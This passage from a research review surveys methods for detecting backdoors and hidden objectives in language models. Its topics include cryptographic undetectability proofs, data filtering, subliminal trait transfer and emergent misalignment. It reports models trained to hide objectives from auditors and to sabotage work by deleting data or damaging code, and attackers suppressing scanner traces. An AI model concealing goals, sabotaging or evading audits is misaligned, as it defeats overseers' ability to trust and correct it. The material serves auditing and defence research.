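The method then measures how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary, using the early layers of the network. The raw measurement is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to strengthen the same tokens. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore turns each token's measurement s into a standard score,

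z = (s − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's measurement in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. A high z means that the change is unusual for that token. In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small model families, the token with the highest score was part of the trigger.

Every model has some highest-scoring token, so an auditor also needs a way to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Khilar's first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because the size of the weight changes also depended on how developers had trained each model. After Khilar rescaled each model's change to the typical size for clean models, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. With only six clean models, though, a method with a false-alarm rate of nearly 40% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none.

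Khilar also tested attackers who knew about the method. One attacker trained the model to keep the measured trace small while it learned the backdoor. The method then failed to find the trigger, and the backdoor worked every time. This shows only that one scanner can fail, whereas mathematical proofs show that some backdoors escape every efficient test. The experiment was also limited to small models and an artificial task. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the trace can help someone find a backdoor but not remove it.

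Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. For each new prompt x, they then add up the remaining difference over the layers l:

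s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖,

where h_l is the activation at layer l. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to get high scores, which gives an auditor a clue to where to look. In one of the test models, for example, gushing praise of Harry Potter set off a quotation from the villain Voldemort, and other prompts about the books could point an auditor towards it.

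Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. On eight backdoored models, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. These scores do not measure how often an auditor would correctly call a model backdoored or clean. The 518 groups included a few that the researchers had deliberately chosen to be close to the triggers. In their tests, an attacker who knew about the method could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

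The method may still be useful when a model has memorised little text for Microsoft's scanner to use. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples.

Triggers that depend on meaning are still hard to find, even when the auditor already knows the harmful action they cause. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known action to its trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

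All the comparison methods need a trustworthy reference model. Sun and colleagues and Khilar both use the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. If someone poisoned the base model during pretraining, both models could contain the same flaw, and comparing them might not reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues can use a reference model from another family, which avoids this problem, but they still have to assume that it is clean. An auditor who uses these methods needs less information about the suspect model's history but more about the reference model's.

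### Blind audits with and without the training data

Human auditors can follow up clues that no scanner was designed to handle. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well auditors do this and whether seeing the training data helps. One group at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who knew nothing about the objective.

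The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. The group taught the model about 52 fictional errors in them, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47. The model then exploited the other five too, which suggested that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favoured. The group also trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

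| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights | Yes | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights, but used only outputs | Yes | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Outputs only | No | 14+ | 70+ | No |

The times for the first three teams end when they found documents about the fictional errors, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which divide a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. People interpret a feature partly by reading the training texts that activate it, so this white-box method also relied on the data. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the texts by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in the fastest team's solution.

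Teams 3 and 4 provide the closest test of whether data access helps, because both studied the model only through its outputs. Team 3 prompted the model to continue a supposed private note, got it to mention reward models and an Oxford study, and planned to search the data for those words. The team found the documents slightly sooner by searching for a fictional name that happened to recur in them, but Marks and colleagues believe the planned search would have worked immediately.

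Team 4 could have found the same information by asking the model, which described all 52 errors when someone asked it directly about the Oxford study. But the team did not know to ask, and it identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours. Without the training data, it also could not rule out simpler explanations, such as that somebody had trained the model directly on each odd behaviour. The other teams used the data to work out where to look and which explanations to discard.

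This is direct evidence that access to data can help people validate a model, but it comes from only one team on each side of the comparison. The teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. Marks and colleagues warn that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because some documents stated the key facts outright. The people who planted the objective also handed over those documents, which a dishonest trainer could leave out.

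Auditors can sometimes identify a harmful model without its training data if the model does not hide its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a human auditor examined two harmless models and three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or damaging code. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. Using the agent's results, the auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours.

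The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually spotted the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores over thousands of them. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Unlike Team 4, the auditor knew to look for sabotage, and was testing models that Treutlein and colleagues had not trained to hide their behaviour.

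The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects whether a method finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used these models to test a method based on changes in the weights. The method did much better than earlier methods on behaviours planted by training on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those planted by training on conversations. An auditor who does not know how a flaw arose cannot tell which result applies.

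### What planted flaws say about accidental ones

Researchers can count the planted flaws a method misses because they know what they planted, but nobody has a list of a model's accidental flaws. Even the clean models in these experiments may have some, since "clean" means only that the researchers planted nothing in them.

If a method misses planted flaws under favourable conditions, there is little reason to rely on it elsewhere. Success is harder to generalise from, because planted flaws often have features that make them easier to find, such as a fixed reply, a few memorised examples or documents that describe the behaviour. Accidental flaws more often come from many small influences, and Marks and colleagues expect some auditing techniques to work less well on those. For example, no single record was wrong in the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues studied, so a search for suspicious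 records would not have revealed the danger to patients with asthma.

Haselhorst and colleagues came closer to testing for an ordinary flaw when they looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5, a released Chinese model in which they had planted nothing. One version of their method scored 0.54, against 0.16 for a random ranking. But they already suspected censorship and knew which prompts would count as relevant. The developers may also have trained the model to censor on purpose, so the flaw is not clearly accidental.

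Accidental flaws are in one respect easier to find than planted backdoors, because nobody is trying to hide them or choosing when they appear. Poor results on planted backdoors therefore don't justify dismissing ordinary testing as a way to find accidental flaws.

Scanning may miss a weakness caused by missing data. If the road-sign folder contains no pictures of snow, the model has no memorised snow pictures for a scanner to extract, and a clean reference model trained on the same folder may have the same weakness. Testing can expose the weakness quickly once somebody thinks to include snowy signs. If the model fails on one snowy sign in ten, a test on 100 independent pictures of snowy signs will almost certainly include a failure.

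## Whether hidden behaviour can be made impossible to find

A later scanner may find a backdoor that current scanners miss. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test could find. The proofs assume that the attacker trains the model. An attacker who can only put false labels into someone else's training data has much less scope to hide a backdoor.

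### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve it. It could sell this service to applicants, and the bank would see nothing wrong when it tested the model on ordinary applications.

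Their definition compares the bank's model with one from an honest trainer. Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h′ a model from the malicious one. A test A examines a model and returns 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A negligible difference shrinks faster than one over any such power.

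A test that wrongly flags 1% of clean models will therefore flag about 1% of backdoored ones, so passing it is no evidence that a model is clean. If one in 100 models from an untrusted trainer has such a backdoor, about one in 100 of those that pass will have it.

The definition covers only what a tester can find before the attacker uses the backdoor. Using the backdoor may still reveal it. In one version, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same key to any input, so anyone who obtains both the original and the changed input can work out the key.

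### The theorem and its conditions

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved one result for testers with black-box access and another for testers with white-box access.

The black-box result applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. If they exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect from the model's outputs. Someone who reads the weights might notice the added mechanism, but could not efficiently find an input that triggers it.

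The white-box result is stronger but covers only certain simple networks. Even a tester with all the weights and the training data cannot tell the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. For one type of network, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anyone who built a working test for the backdoor could use it to solve those problems. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of assumption.

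Both results depend on the trainer being the adversary. In the white-box case, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, so an auditor who checked every training example would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do as well by poisoning the data, since existing statistical defences would probably detect the attempt.

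The theorem also limits what testers can certify about robustness. Suppose a training method always produced models whose answers no small change to the input could flip. If a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in such models, no efficient test can distinguish the robust models from the backdoored ones, even though the key-holder can flip a backdoored model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly.

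Further training may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights.

### How far the theorem reaches

The white-box proofs from 2022 cover networks with a single hidden layer, whose honest weights come from a known random distribution. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that models in ordinary use do not fit this description. Nobody can write down the distribution of a pretrained model's weights, so there is no precise definition of an honest model to compare the backdoored one against.

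The lattice-based backdoor also has a weakness, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key-holder's, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues overcame this for a class of deep networks. Their backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost the same. Without the key, no efficient method can do anything close to this, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could gain only a small advantage in telling the two kinds of network apart. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the advantage is at most about

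√(m/n),

where the first layer reduces n input values to m. Reducing 10,000 values to 100 gives 0.1. In the team's demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 values to 256, which gives 0.57, so the theorem promises little concealment at that size. The networks must also have a random first layer that training never changes, and later layers that roughly preserve distances. Ordinary language models meet neither condition.

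Other researchers have extended these results to more familiar models, with some drawbacks. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues extend undetectability against efficient tests to pretrained image classifiers. Another construction, for language models, uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. It is far too slow to use, and even its models without hidden behaviour must contain scrambled programs.

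So the theorem refutes the general claim that enough testing will expose any backdoor, but nobody has shown that a trainer could use these methods on a commercial language model today. It would be unwise to assume this will remain true, because the 2026 proofs go much further than those of 2022.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works whether or not a model has a backdoor, and compares it to washing your hands without first looking for germs. The defender asks the model randomly chosen questions related to the one they want answered, rather than that question itself, and then combines the answers.

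Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts on a clock face, where numbers wrap round after a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and the program gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. A user who wants 38 + 47 picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 38 + 71, which is 9 after wrapping round, and 47 − 71, which is 76. The user then asks for 9 + 76, which is 85, because the random number cancels out. If the program's errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 201 rounds, the chance of a wrong answer is below 0.1%, even if 38 + 47 is one of the questions the program gets wrong.

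For a model that predicts a number, the defender can do something similar if the true relationship is close to a straight line. To estimate the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two other points on a line through x*, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two predictions to x*. The defender chooses the points so that each, taken by itself, is an ordinary random input, which an accurate model will usually get right whatever an attacker has done to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

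An older defence, smoothing, averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers everywhere near x*. This attack fails against the newer method, which mostly queries the model at points far from x*.

The defence makes no assumption about whether the model has hidden behaviour, and the defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few fresh examples. But it assumes a lot about the true function, which gives the correct answers the model is meant to learn. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. They also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range.

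Accuracy also falls. In the basic linear method, to keep the error in the final answer to at most δ, the suspect model's error must be at most δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. With 100 input values, that is 1/2,000 of the error the defender will accept in the final answer. The loss is much greater for complicated polynomials.

No method of this kind can be efficient for every task, because if the true function has no useful structure, querying the suspect model takes no less work than training a new one. It is hard to see what structure would help the firm with the road-sign reader, since nobody can work out the name of one sign by combining the names of two random signs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

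The defender could also examine each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who uses the model's answers to random inputs to predict its answer to the new input, and raises an alarm if the prediction is wrong. They prove that efficient detection is possible whenever the model belongs to a class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, provided the backdoor affects few enough inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, efficient detection is impossible for the class of all programs of moderate size. Their positive results also require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Real attackers usually choose their own trigger, but Christiano and colleagues say that allowing this would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert.

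### Why poisoned labels cannot carry a cryptographic secret

The defender is in a stronger mathematical position if the attacker can only poison labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether such an attacker could install a trigger rule that no efficient defender could reconstruct. A rule matters more than a single trigger because it may cover endless inputs, such as every sentence in a certain style, which a defender could not block one at a time.

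The argument that this is impossible has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a rule V. It gives V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 if not.
2. The attacker labels m training inputs according to the rule. For a language model, this means pairing each trigger with the harmful response and every other input with a normal one. Nothing else about the training depends on V.
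3. Training on this sample S produces a model. If the backdoor works, the model gives the harmful response to nearly all triggers and to almost nothing else. Anyone can therefore classify an input by running the model and checking its response. In symbols, the classifier is h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x), where B is 1 if the harmful response appears and 0 if it does not.
4. The training procedure has therefore learned V from m labelled examples. A defender who has m such examples can run the same procedure and obtain a classifier that is about as accurate.

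If the backdoor fails on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and wrongly fires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the classifier's overall error is

ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0].

If triggers make up a tenth of the inputs, a 4% failure rate on triggers and a 1% rate of false firing give an overall error rate of 1.3%.

An attacker can't make a backdoor impossible to find by basing its rule on a cryptographic key. If nobody could learn the rule from examples, the attacker's own training could not learn it either, and the backdoor would not work. Supplying the key in the model's input doesn't help, because the defender can read the input. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument about learning applies.

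The defender recovers another trained model that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. It can block new triggers, but it does not necessarily provide a verbal description of the rule.

### What the defender needs

The proof covers only secrets that enter through labels. It excludes attackers who edit the weights, choose the random numbers, connect the model to an outside service or design the training inputs around the secret. A data supplier could design such inputs without touching the training code, so the proof does not cover every form of poisoning and may not cover clean-label attacks, for example.

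The defender also needs white-box access. To rerun the training procedure, the defender must know how the attacker's model was trained, apart from the secret rule.

The most demanding requirement is a supply of labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get them by trying to make the model misbehave, or by studying an attack after it happens. Either may be difficult if the trigger is rare, and a firm that has never seen its sign reader misbehave has no triggers to label.

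Kaneko's proof is also only about recovering a rule, not detecting that one exists. It therefore does not conflict with the theorem of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, which concerns detection and a more powerful attacker, and it does not guarantee that a scanner will find a poisoned model.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In each run, the attacker trained a model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same starting model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples.

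Two of the rules applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The other three rules came from published attacks on text. The table gives the average accuracy across the models whose training data contained 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 0.5.

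| Trigger rule | Attacker's backdoor | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret number is large | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Secret weighted sum | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Grammatical pattern | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

No rule worked well for the attacker but badly for the defender. Secrecy alone did not protect the easy number rule, since both number rules used a secret. With the hard rule, the attacker's models correctly classified 82% to 87% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised many examples without learning the rule. This shows only that ordinary training fails on the rule. Another algorithm might succeed, because lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security.

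Another experiment tested whether a defender could obtain the labelled triggers. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and Kaneko labelled them by checking whether the backdoored model gave the hostile reply. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

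This is encouraging for simple triggers, but the search used the hostile reply as its target, and a real defender may not know what the backdoor makes the model do.

### Why it matters who is untrusted

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, divides attacks by whether the attacker can only manipulate the training data or also controls the training process. The proofs make this division more important, because it affects what a tester can achieve.

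Suppose the road-sign firm trains its own reader on a stranger's folder, starting from random weights it generated itself. The stranger may have poisoned the folder, and the firm's scanner may miss the poisoning. But every known cryptographic backdoor needs a way into the model other than labels, and Kaneko found no poisoning attack that achieved the same kind of secrecy. Better scanners and more effort could therefore still help the firm find the poisoning.

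If the firm buys a finished reader instead, the stranger may have chosen the random numbers or edited the weights. For some networks, the firm could then have no efficient way to find the backdoor, even with the weights and the full dataset. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model is partly in this position. Kaneko's proof requires starting weights that are unrelated to the secret rule, and the firm cannot assume that about weights from a stranger.

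A malicious trainer might use only poisoned labels, and the rule would then be recoverable. But the buyer usually cannot tell from the finished model which method the trainer used, so the buyer needs evidence about the training to find out.

That evidence has to cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that a trainer could prove it had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still have planted a backdoor through its choice of random numbers. To guard against this, the client could supply the numbers, or several parties could generate them together so that no dishonest party controls them. Checking is much harder when the client also depends on the trainer's expertise, because the client may not know which algorithm to agree to.

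A clean scan gives more assurance when evidence about the training rules out tampering by the trainer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 models, five have backdoors planted through poisoned data and five have undetectable backdoors planted by the trainer. A scanner catches 90% of the first group and none of the second, and raises no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to only about 0.55%, and even a scanner that caught every backdoor from poisoned data would leave it at about 0.5%. If evidence about the training rules out tampering by the trainer, the chance before the scan is about 0.5%, and the same clean scan reduces it to about 0.05%.

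## Whether vetted training data are enough, and whether they are needed

A model may behave badly even if an honest trainer uses carefully vetted data, because reviewers mostly judge examples by their content, and a model can learn something from a dataset that no single example reveals. It may also be unnecessary to vet every example, since developers can build systems that tolerate a limited amount of bad data.

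### How developers vet training data

Developers first choose sources, then remove duplicates, because models tend to memorise text that is repeated often. Removing duplicates also stops an attacker who pastes one poisoned page hundreds of times, though not one who rewords it each time. Classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples, score the remaining documents for unwanted content. Outlier tests flag examples that differ from others with the same label, such as a picture labelled "stop" that resembles the speed-limit signs. Nobody can read trillions of words, so people mainly review samples and label the classifiers' training examples.

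Developers usually give short accounts of how they filtered their training data. *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on a family of open models from Google, is typical. It says the developers filtered the pretraining text to reduce unsafe output and removed some personal information and material that overlapped with their tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, found that leading developers who mentioned removing harmful text did not give precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked.

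Even a good filter can miss enough poisoned documents for an attack to succeed. If an attacker submits 5,000 and the filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

### What filtering can remove

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. The team used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then searched the training data for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A classifier could judge the rest, using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms.

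The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data. On questions that did not list the possible answers side by side, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

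Filtering can also remove parts of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from otherwise useful pages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did about as well in other subjects as it would have without filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

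These experiments show that training data strongly affect what a model knows, but someone can restore knowledge that filtering removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested models that analyse proteins after removing viral proteins from their training data. The filtering weakened the largest model's predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left its predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable text. Having that text may matter more than the computing, since the text and tests used in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks cost over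 200,000 dollars to make.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models, when given a passage containing the answer, used it as well as unfiltered models did. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Filtering can therefore support a claim about what a model can answer unaided, but it gives much less assurance about what the model will do with information from elsewhere.

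### Traits that pass through filtered data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
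2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a second copy of the same original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

In one version, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, even though a reviewer could read every training example without finding any mention of wolves.

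Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version starts with a teacher whose weights differ from the student's by a small amount d. Let J describe how the model's outputs on some prompt change when its weights change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. To find out whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

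dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The result cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. The argument depends on the two models having nearly the same weights. It also covers only a small step and doesn't predict how strongly a particular trait will appear.

The numbers carry the trait in only a few places. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training removed most of the effect.

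Training data can pass stricter checks than a search for unwanted words and still carry a trait of the model that wrote them. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave each teacher model a favorite animal and had it write out solutions to school arithmetic problems. They then removed every solution that had a wrong answer or mentioned the animal. After training on the remaining solutions, one student, a Gemma model, became 13.3 percentage points more likely to name its teacher's animal. The average rise across five models was only 3.3 points, and some preferences did not transfer.

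A student can pick up a teacher's trait even without training on the teacher's words. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student learned from its own answers and picked up the trait through the scores a judge model gave them. The trait the student acquires may also differ slightly from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could increase the student's preference for a related colour more than for that colour itself, so a test for the exact trait might miss the change.

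### When the hidden trait disappears

Subliminal learning is fragile and works most reliably when the teacher and student come from the same original model. In the judge experiment, the researchers detected no transfer when they used a different model to build a judge with the same preference.

The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank determines its size. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32, weaker at much lower and higher ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights. The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in 12.9% without the system prompt it had seen in training.

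This fragility offers limited reassurance. A developer who trains and deploys a model with the same default prompt will meet that condition without trying. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but outsiders can't tell whether the LoRA explanation applies there because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The models may not always need to be related, either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

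Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced the effect by penalising the student for moving away from the original model early in training. Their method minimises

L_task + λ(t) · KL(original ‖ student),

where L_task is the ordinary training error and KL measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight λ starts at 1, stays there for the first of three passes through the data, and then falls steadily to zero. With number sequences, the average rise in preference for the teacher's animal fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. With the arithmetic solutions it fell from 3.3 to 0.85, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement in arithmetic. Rewording the prompts and freezing parts of the network worked less consistently.

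A developer may also want to know what the hidden trait is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for whatever stays the same when one teacher generates data for many different tasks. They train the same original model separately on each dataset and record the change in its weights. A skill such as arithmetic appears strongly in some of these changes and weakly in others, whereas a trait of the teacher appears about equally in all of them. If Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how the changes vary, they estimate the trait's direction as

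û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖,

which plays down the directions that vary most. They can then exaggerate that direction until the model starts to mention the trait in unrelated answers, or remove it. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, this recovered animal preferences without anyone naming them in advance. But the calculation always produces some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

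Subliminal learning shows that inspecting the content of data is not enough. The number lists came from a teacher model with an unwanted preference, which a record of their origin would have shown, so the result doesn't show that data can be trustworthy in every respect and still pass on a trait. Reviewers of model-written text need to know which model wrote it and whether anyone had examined that model.

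### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer who knows exactly where training data came from can also misjudge their effect on a model. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which programming requests were answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In their tests, models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, did not show it.

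The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected because their results were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

A security scanner might have rejected the insecure code, but some other datasets would pass almost any check. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that mixes about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers shared an unusual format, and when questions asked for that format, the trained models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) recounts an accidental case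 in which researchers trained a model on bird names without noticing that the names were archaic, and the model began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both runs, both with more than 200 billion weights, and three others did so in one run. The choice of data may partly explain why so few open models became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which a model with 32 billion weights showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers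 in a 70-billion-weight model from zero to 40.7%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made comparison easier by training eight open models identically on 13 datasets. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, cause the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

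### Defences that can hide the problem

Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. They saved copies of each model during training and found that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the intended task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs in which the model became misaligned, they could have stopped before that point and kept at least 90% of the skill. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task as well but stayed better aligned. Small details of the data can also distort such experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the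 answers.

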